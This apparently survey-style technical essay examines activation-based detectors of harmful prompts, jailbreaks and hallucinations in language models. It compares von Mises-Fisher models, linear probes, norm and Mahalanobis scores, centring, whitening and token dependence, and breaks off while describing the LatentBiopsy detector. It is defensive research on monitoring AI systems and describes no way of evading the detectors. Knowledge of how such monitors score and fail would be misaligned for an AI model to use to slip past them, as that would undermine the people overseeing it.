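Comparing a prompt with both the harmful and harmless means can improve on cosine similarity to the harmful mean alone. Suppose prompt A has a cosine of 0.55 with the harmful mean and 0.60 with the harmless one, while prompt B has cosines of 0.50 and 0.40. Cosine similarity to the harmful mean ranks A as more suspicious, but subtracting the harmless cosine gives −0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, which ranks B as more suspicious. This matters for activations because they tend to share a common direction that raises both cosines. But this subtraction does not require a von Mises-Fisher model.

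A vMF classifier and a linear probe can still learn different weights w from the same data. With 256 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, some linear probe will almost always fit any labelling of the prompts perfectly, even a random one. Logistic regression therefore needs a penalty on large weights to choose among many perfect fits. The vMF method averages the activations in each class, and if activations followed vMF distributions, it would make better use of a small sample than logistic regression.

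The noise floor can remove this advantage. Suppose both classes have a true κ of 964, but there are ten harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The usual estimates of κ are then about 1,824 for the harmful class and 974 for the harmless class. The harmful mean direction gets almost twice the weight of the harmless one, only because the harmful sample is smaller.

Other elaborate methods also reduce to linear probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector of hallucinations, meaning claims that a source text does not support. The detector averages a model's activations over an answer, rescales each coordinate, compresses the result with principal component analysis and applies logistic regression. The steps after averaging are linear, except for the final conversion to a probability, which does not change the ranking of answers. The detector therefore ranks answers by one dot product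 with the averaged activations, plus a constant. It takes under half a millisecond, not counting the time to compute the activations.

### One direction, two concentrations

The best boundary between two von Mises-Fisher classes is flat, even when their spreads differ. For normal distributions in ordinary space, different spreads give a curved boundary. If a tight cluster sits inside a loose one, for example, the best boundary is a closed curve around the tight cluster. The curve comes from a term in the log-likelihood ratio that contains the squared length of the vector. On the sphere, every vector has length 1, so that term is constant. A flat boundary meets the sphere in a circle, so the classifier can still enclose the tight cluster.

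Take an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, and suppose that harmful and harmless prompts share the mean direction μ, with κ = 10 for harmful prompts and κ = 2 for harmless ones. With the three-dimensional formula for C(κ), the log-likelihood ratio is

8 μᵀx + log(10 / sinh 10) − log(2 / sinh 2) = 8 μᵀx − 6.41

The log-likelihood ratio is zero when μᵀx is about 0.80, an angle of 37°. A prompt closer to μ than that is more likely under the harmful distribution. The boundary encloses 86% of harmful prompts and 33% of harmless ones, and the AUROC is 0.83. Cosine similarity to μ gives exactly the same AUROC and, with a threshold of 0.80, the same decisions.

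In high dimensions, a difference in concentration is even easier to detect with cosine similarity. In 4,096 dimensions, vectors from a vMF with κ = 964 have an average cosine of 0.224 with μ. Increasing κ by only 13%, to 1,092, raises the average to 0.250. The standard deviation is about 0.014 in both cases, so cosine similarity separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. A difference in spread is therefore no reason to prefer a vMF classifier, at least for classifying one activation at a time.

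### Models that do go further

A linear probe on activations scaled to unit length can only flag a cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. A method that flags a region of a different shape can detect patterns that the probe misses.

| Method | What it can flag | Can a linear probe on unit activations do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| One vMF, or one vMF per class | A single cap | Yes |
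| Mixture of vMFs | Several caps, or everything outside them | Not in general |
| Squared cosine (Watson) | Both ends of an axis, or the band between them | No |
| Two-sided angle score | Angles that are too small or too large | No |
| Quadratic model (Bingham or Kent) | Ovals and more complicated regions | Not in general |
| Statistic of a group of vectors | A whole group that is unusually tight or loose | No |

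A mixture of vMFs is a weighted sum of vMF densities, each with its own mean direction and concentration. It suits a class with several clusters, such as harmful prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm. Suppose harmful prompts cluster at 0° and 180° on a circle, and harmless ones at 90° and 270°. No single straight line separates the two classes, but a mixture with two components per class does.

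This example depends on having only two dimensions. If no cluster centre is a weighted sum of the others, some vector w gives a score of +1 at every harmful centre and −1 at every harmless one. A few dozen centres in unrelated directions almost certainly meet this condition in 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe can then separate the harmful clusters from the harmless ones too, unless the clusters spread too far around their centres. Mixtures are probably more useful when a researcher has only harmless examples. The detector can then flag prompts that are far from every harmless cluster, a region that no single cap can describe.

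Squaring the cosine gives opposite directions the same score. Suppose half of the harmful activations lie near μ and half near −μ, while the harmless ones are roughly perpendicular to μ. Ranking by cosine similarity to μ gives an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the harmful activations score above the harmless ones and half below. Ranking by the squared cosine separates the classes perfectly.

A two-sided score flags an angle that is too far above or below its usual value. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* uses one because harmful prompts made larger angles with its reference line than harmless prompts did in one model family, and smaller angles in another. Without harmful examples, a researcher would not know whether to look for larger or smaller angles.

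Two-sided scores also fix a problem with using vMF density as a score in high dimensions. The density is highest at μ, but almost none of the distribution's vectors lie near μ, because the region around it is so small. With κ = 964 in 4,096 dimensions, the vectors make an average angle of about 77° with μ, with a standard deviation of less than 1°. A density-based detector would score an activation at 10° from μ as extremely typical, although a sample would in practice never contain one. A two-sided score would flag that activation because it is much closer to μ than expected.

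*Trust The Typical* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. It represented each of 10,000 safe prompts as an embedding, a vector with 1,024 coordinates, and measured how far these embeddings lie from their mean. The distances closely followed a chi distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is about 2% of its mean. Typical prompts therefore lie in a thin shell, and a prompt can be unusual because it is too close to the centre or too far from it.

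Quadratic models can describe elongated clusters. The Bingham log-density is a constant plus xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix that sets how densely vectors gather along each axis. The Kent distribution adds a linear term, so it can distinguish the two ends of an axis. In 4,096 dimensions, A has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 separate entries, or about 8.4 million, which is nearly 33,000 per prompt with 256 labelled prompts. Compressing the activations to their first ten principal components reduces A to 55 entries but discards any signal in the remaining dimensions.

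Group statistics, such as the mean resultant length, measure properties that a single activation does not have. Ten activations could each be unremarkable but unusually close to one another. *D-Score* (2026) looks for hallucinations by measuring how many directions a model's activations spread across as it processes a text.

### What length does to a score

Let h be an activation before normalization, so that x = h/‖h‖. Many detectors score h by its raw projection r·h, where r is a unit vector. As with any linear probe, this score is the cosine similarity between r and h multiplied by the norm ‖h‖.

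*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of score to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It projects activations from selected parts of the text onto a refusal direction and averages the results. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean for a set of benign prompts. This should let through about 97.5% of benign prompts if the projections are normally distributed and the benign prompts in use resemble those in the set.

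In these two invented cases, the detector should give the harmful prompt the higher score:

| Case | Prompt | Norm | Cosine similarity | Raw projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising helps | Harmful | 50 | 0.30 | 15 |
| Normalising helps | Harmless | 200 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Normalising discards the signal | Harmful | 120 | 0.20 | 24 |
| Normalising discards the signal | Harmless | 60 | 0.20 | 12 |

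In the first case, the harmless prompt has the higher raw projection only because its activation is four times as long. In the second, the angles are identical and only the norm separates the prompts.

Normalising also changes which boundaries a linear probe can draw. Multiplying the vMF score w·x + b by the norm gives w·h + b‖h‖, so unless b is zero, the vMF boundary is a cone in the space of full-length activations, like the 37° boundary above. A linear probe trained on raw activations cannot reproduce that cone because it can draw only a flat boundary, but one trained on activations divided by their norms can.

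### How much norms vary

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured norms three-quarters of the way through the layers of seven models, using ten kinds of text. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the norm was 6–9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. They think Gemma's figure is high because of where the model rescales its vectors.

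Suppose cosine similarity to r averages 0.20 for harmful prompts and 0.10 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each class. The AUROC for cosine similarity is then 0.99. If norms vary by 8%, independently of everything else, using the raw projection instead hardly changes the AUROC. If they vary by 53%, the raw projection's AUROC falls to about 0.8.

Norms also vary more in some kinds of text than in others. In Gemma-2-9B, their spread was 17% on biomedical questions and 82% on online comments. A threshold for raw projections that produced few false alarms on biomedical questions could produce many more on online comments.

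Activation norms depend heavily on a token's position, so the spread in norms rose to between 100% and 479% when Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens in their prompts. The first token in Llama and Qwen models can have a far longer activation than the rest, so a plain average over a prompt could reflect mainly that token. Normalising each token's activation before averaging, or leaving out the first token, avoids this.

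Raw projections are also hard to compare across models. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) measured how far apart posts about self-harm and control posts lay along a difference-in-means direction. The gap was 3.1 for a small Llama model on one dataset and 6,767 for a Gemma model on another. The study therefore divided each gap by the standard deviation of the projections, which puts models on one scale but does not correct for differences in norm between prompts.

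### Does a trained probe need the norm?

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether norms carry information about a concept by training linear probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone. They used seven models and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on the sentiment of reviews. In all 28 combinations, accuracy with unit-length activations was within one percentage point of accuracy with raw ones, and the average difference was below 0.1 points. Probes that used only the norm were 45–58% accurate, close to guessing.

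This is good evidence that normalising activations loses little information about these concepts, but it does not cover refusal, deception or harmful intent. A linear probe on the norm can also only detect whether one class tends to have longer activations than the other, so it would miss a class that included both unusually long and unusually short ones.

Normalising made little difference in Gemma, even though norms vary widely there, probably because training can adjust the probe's direction, w. If harmful prompts have positive cosines with w and harmless ones have negative cosines, a threshold of zero separates them whatever their norms, because multiplying by a positive norm doesn't change the sign. If both classes have positive cosines with a fixed direction, the threshold has to be above zero, so a prompt's norm can affect which side it falls on.

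Transformers are also designed to use direction more than length. In most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so what the layer computes depends on the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all on its length. Length matters when the layer adds its result back, because a longer activation turns less. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 20 turns the activation by 27°, but turns one of length 100 by only 6°.

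In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model, or changed their lengths, moving them the same straight-line distance either way. For the smallest disturbance, rotation raised the model's error in predicting text about 40 times as much as changing the length did. But changing the length did more harm to the model's ability to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. With a disturbance of 5, when typical lengths were 15–25, changing the length cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it to 87.9%. Length therefore affects some of what this model does, but Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm, the type of rescaling in Llama and Qwen, so the result may not carry over to those models.

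### Norms as detectors

If harmful prompts or false answers changed the length of activations, a detector could use length directly. So far, the evidence that they do is weak.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) averaged the norms at each layer and token position separately for benign prompts and jailbreaks. The two sets of averages were broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral models, with small but consistent differences at particular layers and positions. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test how well those differences would identify individual jailbreaks, and their detector uses patterns in the full activations instead.

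A second indication comes from a baseline in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* that scored prompts by their straight-line distance from the average safe activation, which depends on length as well as angle. In two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this baseline nearly matched the paper's angle-based detector. But harmful prompts were nearer than safe ones in some layers and farther in others, so a detector would need harmful examples to determine whether a larger or smaller distance indicates harm.

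In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had small open models read a source document and another model's answer. They combined 18 kinds of measurement to predict whether the answer was a hallucination. Some were norms, on the theory that the residual stream's norm keeps growing from layer to layer when an answer draws on the source and levels off early when it doesn't. On the RAGTruth test set, the best AUROC for each of the seven reading models was between 0.81 and 0.84.

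Norms contributed little to this result. Two attention measurements, how much the model attended to the source and how widely it spread that attention, accounted for over 88% of the total feature importance in one of the classifiers. The other 16 measurements, including all the norms, made up the rest. Singh and colleagues did not report how well norms alone would perform.

Singh and colleagues also tested the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they had not used for training, and got an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.77. In all seven models, the norm (vector length) of the output from each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, reversed direction. If larger norms had indicated hallucination in the training data, they now indicated faithful answers, and vice versa. They attribute the reversal to the length of the source documents, which they had cut to 1,200 characters for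 training but which averaged about 3,000 in the new benchmark. The rate at which the residual stream's norm grew from layer to layer kept its direction, so it may be a safer choice than the norm at any one layer.

Norms have also failed to detect unusual inputs in at least one other field. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on neural networks that predict the properties of materials. The norm of the network's internal vector had an average AUROC of 0.500, the same as guessing. *MOOD* suggests that the norm may have followed the size of the predicted property instead of how familiar the material was. Language models work differently, but they may have the same problem if the norm mainly reflects something like text length or topic.

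A researcher who suspects that length matters can give a probe the unit activation and add the logarithm of the activation's original norm as one extra input. The researcher can then check the probe's weight on that input against new data, which would expose a reversal like the one on LLM-AggreFact.

### Normalising before Mahalanobis scoring

The best evidence that normalising can help comes from image classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector h lies from a class mean m, allowing for the fact that the class spreads more in some directions than in others:

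d² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. A deviation of 5 adds little to the distance in a direction where the class varies by 10, but a lot where it varies by 1. A detector computes an input's distance to each class mean and flags the input if all the distances are large. Because the formula is quadratic, this can detect patterns that cosine similarity misses.

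Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, divided each vector by its norm before estimating m and Σ. They tested this on 44 image models and five collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the standard method accepted 42.5% of unfamiliar images, and the normalised version accepted 34.9%. For one model, SwinV2-B, the figure fell from 41.6% to 26.7%.

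They traced the improvement to the norms, or lengths, of the vectors. The method assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, which in high dimensions implies that norms within a class are nearly constant. In many of the models, they varied far more. Images with longer vectors therefore got larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Blank and single-colour images, which should be easy to flag, often have short vectors and so escaped detection. On 17 simple tests with artificial images, the standard method failed 5, 10 and 14 for three of the models. After normalising, all three passed every test.

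Normalising made the results worse for three of the 44 models, by two to three percentage points. Two of the three were among the best models with the standard method, and Müller and Hein found that their norms already roughly matched what a normal distribution predicts. Normalising corrects little in such models, and it discards any information the norm carries.

The normalised method also outperformed a nearest-neighbour search by cosine similarity, which missed 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average. A quadratic model of unit vectors can therefore beat cosine similarity by a wide margin. But Müller and Hein estimated Σ from over a million training images, for vectors of about 1,000 coordinates. A safety researcher with 200 prompts and vectors of 4,096 coordinates cannot invert the estimated Σ without first simplifying it.

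If the same explanation holds for language models, normalising should help Mahalanobis scoring most in models such as Gemma-2-9B, where norms vary widely. It should make less difference in Llama and Qwen models when the score uses only the last token of a prompt.

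## Do real activations meet the assumptions of these methods?

The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution has a single peak and spreads equally in every direction around it. Its standard estimators and tests treat each vector as an independent draw, and tests of uniformity assume a baseline with no preferred direction. Activations violate all these assumptions to some extent. How much this matters depends on the statistic, and most violations are easy to check for.

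### A shared offset

Suppose every activation is the sum of an offset m, shared by all prompts, and a varying part z. In thousands of dimensions, the varying parts of unrelated prompts are roughly perpendicular to each other and to m. If m and z are equally long, the offset accounts for half of each activation's squared length, and two unrelated activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In a large sample, R̄ is then √0.5, or 0.71, and κ is about 5,800 in 4,096 dimensions. A researcher who measured only harmful prompts might mistake this concentration for a property of harmful prompts, although any other prompts would give the same result.

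A long offset also squeezes real differences into a narrow range. If the offset is a times as long as the varying part, and the varying parts of two activations have cosine c, the activations themselves have cosine

(a² + c) / (a² + 1)

With a = 1, values of −0.4 and 0.4 for c become 0.30 and 0.70. With a = 10, they become 0.986 and 0.994.

Some models are close to the second case. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied how similarly 21 models represent different languages, using translations of the same sentences into ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random pairs of activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. If an offset alone were responsible, it would be about 2.5 times as long as the varying part at 0.86 and 10 times as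 long at 0.99.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures anisotropy with the average cosine between random pairs of activations and with the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average activation divided by the average activation length. Both take little compute. When all activations have the same norm, the mean-norm ratio equals R̄. If it is well above R̄, a few long activations probably share a direction. Any R̄ or κ for harmful prompts should come with the same statistic for unrelated prompts.

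### Dominant coordinates and massive activations

A few very large coordinates can also raise the cosine similarity between activations. Suppose one coordinate accounts for 90% of every activation's squared length and always has the same sign. It adds 0.9 to every cosine, and the other coordinates together add or subtract at most 0.1, so every cosine is at least 0.8, even between two activations whose other coordinates are exactly opposite.

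Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that such coordinates dominate cosine similarity and named them "rogue dimensions", as *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recounts. Recent work focuses on an extreme form, massive activations, which often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). They appear in a few coordinates of the first token or of other tokens that carry little meaning.

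The 2026 papers largely agree on how massive activations develop. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they stay about the same size as the residual stream carries them through the middle layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also finds them outside standard transformers, in models that mix ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

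These tokens can dominate a prompt's average and so make unrelated prompts look alike. Suppose two unrelated prompts have 50 tokens each. The first token has norm 1,000 and the same direction in both, while the other 49 tokens in each prompt have norm 20 and pairwise cosines of 0.3. The two averages then have a cosine of about 0.77, all of it due to the first token. Analyzing only the last token mostly avoids this problem.

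A high average cosine can have different causes. Holmström and colleagues also counted how many principal components are needed to cover 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but OPT needs 3,477 components and Qwen3 needs two. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so an offset does not affect the count. OPT's activations therefore seem to share a large offset and vary in many directions around it, whereas nearly all of Qwen3's variation lies in a plane. A few tokens with massive activations could produce Qwen3's pattern.

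### What centring does

Centring subtracts the mean activation from every activation. This removes the offset, so the cosine between two activations goes back to c. It also removes any large coordinate whose value barely changes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) points out that massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs and so contribute little to the variance. That holds when every activation comes from the same position in its prompt. But in a pool of all tokens, only a few have massive activations, so centring doesn't remove the large coordinates.

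Centring matters less for rankings than for R̄ and κ. One measure that Holmström and colleagues compared is how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity come from other languages. Centring changed this measure by 0.003 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An offset raises all the cosines together, so the nearest neighbours mostly stay the same, but more cosines can exceed a fixed threshold.

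The mean used for centring should come from separate data. If a researcher centres ten activations on their own mean, the centred activations sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, R̄ is 0 and their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the prompts were.

The choice of reference prompts can also make equally varied classes appear to differ in concentration. Suppose harmful and harmless activations vary equally around their own class means, and the distance between the two means is half the typical distance from an activation to its own class mean. After centring on the harmless mean, R̄ is about 0 for harmless prompts and 0.45 for harmful ones. Centring on the harmful mean reverses the two figures. R̄ and κ depend on the chosen origin, so they can't be used to tell which class is more varied. The average squared distance from each class's own mean can be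 used for this if the two classes have similar norms.

### Whitening, and where concepts lie

If some coordinates still dominate after centring, a researcher can divide each one by its standard deviation, which is how Timkey and van Schijndel repaired cosine similarity. Whitening goes further. It rescales the data along their principal components, so that the variance is the same in every direction:

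h′ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − m)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix. The ordinary distance between two whitened activations equals their Mahalanobis distance before whitening.

Whitening can change angles a great deal. For example, the centred vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of 37°. If they come from data whose standard deviation is 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

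Whitening can erase any clusters in the activations when there are few prompts. Two hundred centred activations in 4,096 dimensions span at most 199 dimensions. If the researcher estimates the covariance Σ from those same activations and whitens within that span, every pair ends up with the same cosine, −1/199. Whitening therefore needs a large reference set, or a method that limits how much it scales up directions with little variance.

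Whitening might help if the concepts of interest lie in directions with little variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this on 27 concepts, such as male versus female and various verb forms, in 17 models. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each concept from the final layer. They then ranked the principal directions of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each token, by variance. Starting from the highest-variance direction, they added up how much of each concept direction's squared length lay along these principal directions. The concepts reached half of their squared length once the principal directions counted so far held 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for a random direction, so the concepts tended to lie in lower-variance directions.

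Subtracting the activations of paired words could create this result as an artifact, by cancelling whatever the words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of learned directions. Both methods gave the same pattern in the models where they worked. However, the spectrum describes the model's vocabulary rather than its activations, so the result doesn't show that concepts lie where activations vary least. None of the concepts concerned safety. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference from random directions was almost zero.

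They tested whether whitening by the unembedding covariance helps carry concept directions over from one language to another, and the results were discouraging. Whitening did better than no whitening 50.3% of the time. A control that applied the same scaling factors along random directions did better 51.0% of the time.

Guda found that the direction of the token a model is about to predict lies 84–87° from the main axes along which activations vary between prompts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89° from any given axis, so angles this large are not very surprising.

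The language study gives the clearest evidence that low-variance directions can carry important information. In the layers of Qwen3-8B where two principal components cover 98% of the variance, a probe on those two components identified a text's language no better than chance, while a probe on everything else was 96–99% accurate. A refusal or deception detector that first compresses activations to their top principal components could lose its signal in the same way.

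### Unequal spread around the mean

Even after centring, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) collected the vectors that each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream for 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer's vectors clustered in roughly 500–800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

The variation between prompts can occupy even fewer dimensions. Guda measured it with the participation ratio, which equals the number of dimensions when the variance is spread evenly over them and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in a single direction. Across ten chat models, the ratio averaged about 4 for 224 short questions and about 14 for 96 opening lines of stories. These figures depend heavily on the prompts. The short questions were 14 items with 16 wordings each, so they had few ways to differ.

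A vMF model can't detect some unusual activations when a class spreads unequally around its mean direction. Suppose a class has an R̄ of 0.71, so that about half of each unit activation's squared length is at right angles to the mean direction. Suppose also that half of this perpendicular part lies in ten directions and the rest is spread over the other 4,085. The standard deviation is then about 0.16 along each of the ten directions and 0.008 along each of the others. A deviation of 0.16 is therefore ordinary along one of the ten directions, but it is 20 standard deviations along any of the others. The vMF density is the same for two activations with these deviations if they make the same angle with the mean.

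The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution assumes that activations vary equally in all directions around their mean direction. One way to test this is to remove each vector's component along the mean direction, scale the remainders to length 1 and average their squared pairwise cosines. Dividing 1 by that average estimates the effective number of dimensions in which the remainders vary. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the result should be close to 4,095 if the vMF fits.

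The Llama study shows why this matters for significance tests. It used a cosine of −0.1 as the cutoff for deciding when one layer's contribution points against the previous layer's. For uniformly random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, cosines have a standard deviation of 0.016, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. But the study measured the cosines between adjacent layers' contributions on unrelated tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033, about what random vectors in 940 dimensions would give. The cutoff was therefore only about three standard deviations from zero. Measuring the null distribution is safer than relying on a formula that depends on the dimension p.

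### More than one peak

Kulkarni advises checking whether directional data have one peak, several or none before choosing a model. R̄ can't distinguish these cases. For example, two equally large, tight clusters at right angles have an average vector of (½, ½), so R̄ is 0.71, the same as for activations whose shared offset is as long as their varying part. A vMF fitted to the two clusters would peak halfway between them, 45° from every actual vector.

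Checking each vector's cosine with the mean direction doesn't help either, because that is also 0.71 for every vector in both clusters. Pairwise cosines do reveal the difference. The table compares three large samples in 4,096 dimensions:

| Shape of the data | R̄ | Cosine with the mean direction | Pairwise cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| vMF with κ ≈ 5,800 | 0.71 | Close to 0.71 | 0.50, give or take 0.01 |
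| Offset plus equally long variation in only ten dimensions | 0.71 | Close to 0.71 | 0.50, give or take 0.16 |
| Two tight clusters at right angles | 0.71 | Close to 0.71 | Half near 0, half near 1 |

Activations from safety datasets probably often have several peaks, because researchers tend to build these datasets from a few topics and templates. In all ten chat models, Guda's prompts were closer together within groups than between groups in the next-to-last layer, along the few directions in which the prompts varied most. A histogram of pairwise cosines takes seconds to make. If it shows several peaks, a mixture of vMFs or a separate analysis for each topic is better than a single vMF.

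### Published checks of the vMF model

Two papers that build detectors on the vMF include evidence for that assumption in their appendices. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks for false answers by adding a learned vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, to a model's activations. The vector pushes true and false answers apart, and the paper models each class with a vMF. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) uses a similar design to tell machine-written text from human writing.

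Two studies checked whether activation norms are nearly constant. Park and colleagues plotted the norms of last-token activations at the final layer, which were around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300–330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. They describe this as typical of activations that have passed through RMSNorm. RMSNorm rescales every vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so we should expect nearly constant norms at that point. Liang and Li averaged activations over the last eight layers and the final 20% of tokens, and also found tightly grouped norms in three models and four kinds of text.

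Guda tested norms more formally. For vectors with thousands of independent coordinates, theory predicts nearly equal norms, with a standard deviation of about 1.1% of the mean in 4,096 dimensions. In seven models with 40 prompts each, the standard deviation was 2.3–3.6% of the mean, which is two to three times the prediction in most cases but still small. But the prompts were all short questions with one-word answers. Norms varied more in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, which used more varied texts, especially for Gemma-2-9B. Guda's two Gemma models had a standard deviation of about 3%. Much of the difference is probably because Guda's prompts were so similar to each other.

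Constant norms only justify dropping the length of the activations, not assuming that their directions follow a vMF distribution. The two tight clusters in the table could have identical norms and still be far from a vMF distribution.

Liang and Li also checked for a single peak by fitting a mean direction to each class and plotting each text's cosine with it. The histograms had one peak, and the estimates of κ were similar for human and machine writing. But two tight clusters at right angles would also produce a single peak in this test. The plots used activations without the added vector, whereas the detector applies the vMF to activations with it. Neither paper tested whether the spread was equal in every direction.

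Park and colleagues chose κ = 10 because it worked best on validation data among 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 100, rather than estimating κ from the data. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a vMF distribution with κ = 10 is almost uniform, with an average cosine of 0.002 between its vectors and the mean direction, so it can't describe the compact clusters that the method tries to create. In practice, κ controls how sharply the detector's probabilities respond to a difference in cosine. Liang and Li make this role explicit by using a separate number for it during training.

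The detectors can work even if activations don't follow a vMF distribution. Both scores depend only on the difference between an activation's cosines with two class means, so each is a linear probe on unit activations. Liang and Li also set their threshold by counting false alarms on human-written texts instead of calculating it from the vMF's tails. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rates on four test sets were between 0.8% and 1.3%.

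### Dependence between tokens

A researcher with 20 prompts of 50 tokens has 1,000 activations but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. The standard correction is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

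design effect = 1 + (B − 1)ρ

Here B is the number of observations per cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. With B = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7. The 1,000 tokens therefore carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be about four times as wide as the usual formula gives.

For unit activations, ρ can be calculated from average cosines:

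ρ = (within − between) / (1 − between)

"Within" is the average cosine between tokens of the same prompt, and "between" is the average cosine between tokens of different prompts. Averages of 0.65 and 0.50 give a ρ of 0.3. Subtracting the "between" average stops a shared offset from counting as dependence.

Dependence between tokens of the same prompt can make random directions look concentrated. Suppose the 20 prompts point in unrelated directions, so that the average cosine is 0 between tokens of different prompts but 0.3 between tokens of the same prompt. The noise floor for R̄ then rises from 0.032 to 0.125, and the standardised Rayleigh statistic is about 665, against a significance threshold of 1.65. Estimating κ from pairs corrects the usual small-sample bias but still gives about 500. Averaging only the cosines between tokens of different prompts, or using one vector per prompt, fixes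 the problem.

Real activations within a text depend strongly on each other. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that a combination of the previous 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Even 500 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12%. The paper also found that the correlations change with a token's position in the text, so a single ρ describes them only roughly.

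Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between centred activations at different distances in a text, in five models. These correlations generally grew with depth. At long distances they levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Shuffling the tokens left only this constant part. The rest of the correlation came largely from features that stay active over many tokens, and removing all active features from the earlier tokens cut the correlation by 44–68%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that feature signals fade more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

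Subtracting each text's average activation removes the part that stays constant across the text, but this could be a mistake in safety work, because when a whole prompt is harmful, the signal may be in that average. Treating the prompt as the unit of analysis, including in bootstraps and permutation tests, keeps the signal and still gives valid error bars.

Prompts can depend on each other too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and sets of paraphrases. With ten sets of ten paraphrases and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 within each set, 100 prompts give about as much information as 27 independent ones.

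Dependence between observations makes thresholds less precise, as well as averages. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 scores for partial solutions to 500 questions. The standard formula gave an effective sample size of 812, while resampling whole questions to set a cutoff implied about 1,300. The 64 effective observations in the earlier example would be far too few for a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, because on average fewer than one of them would lie above the threshold.

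## Do harmful prompts sit at a distinctive angle?

Isaac Llorente-Saguer, an independent researcher, tested whether harmful prompts sit at a distinctive angle in two 2026 papers. In March, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* presented LatentBiopsy, a detector that learns from harmless prompts alone and picked out harmful ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. A month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* described a flaw in the data behind that result. With the flaw removed, a similar untrained score did no better than a random direction. Detectors trained on labelled examples still worked well, but those that used angles did slightly worse than those that didn't.

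### How LatentBiopsy scores a prompt

LatentBiopsy works at one layer of a model and needs 200 safe prompts:

1. Run the safe prompts through the model and keep the activation at each prompt's last token.
2. Find the first principal component of these activations and take a unit vector c along it.
3. For each safe prompt, calculate the angle θ between its activation h and c, which is arccos(h·c / ‖h‖).
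4. Fit a normal distribution to the 200 angles, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
5. Score a new prompt by the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at the prompt's angle.
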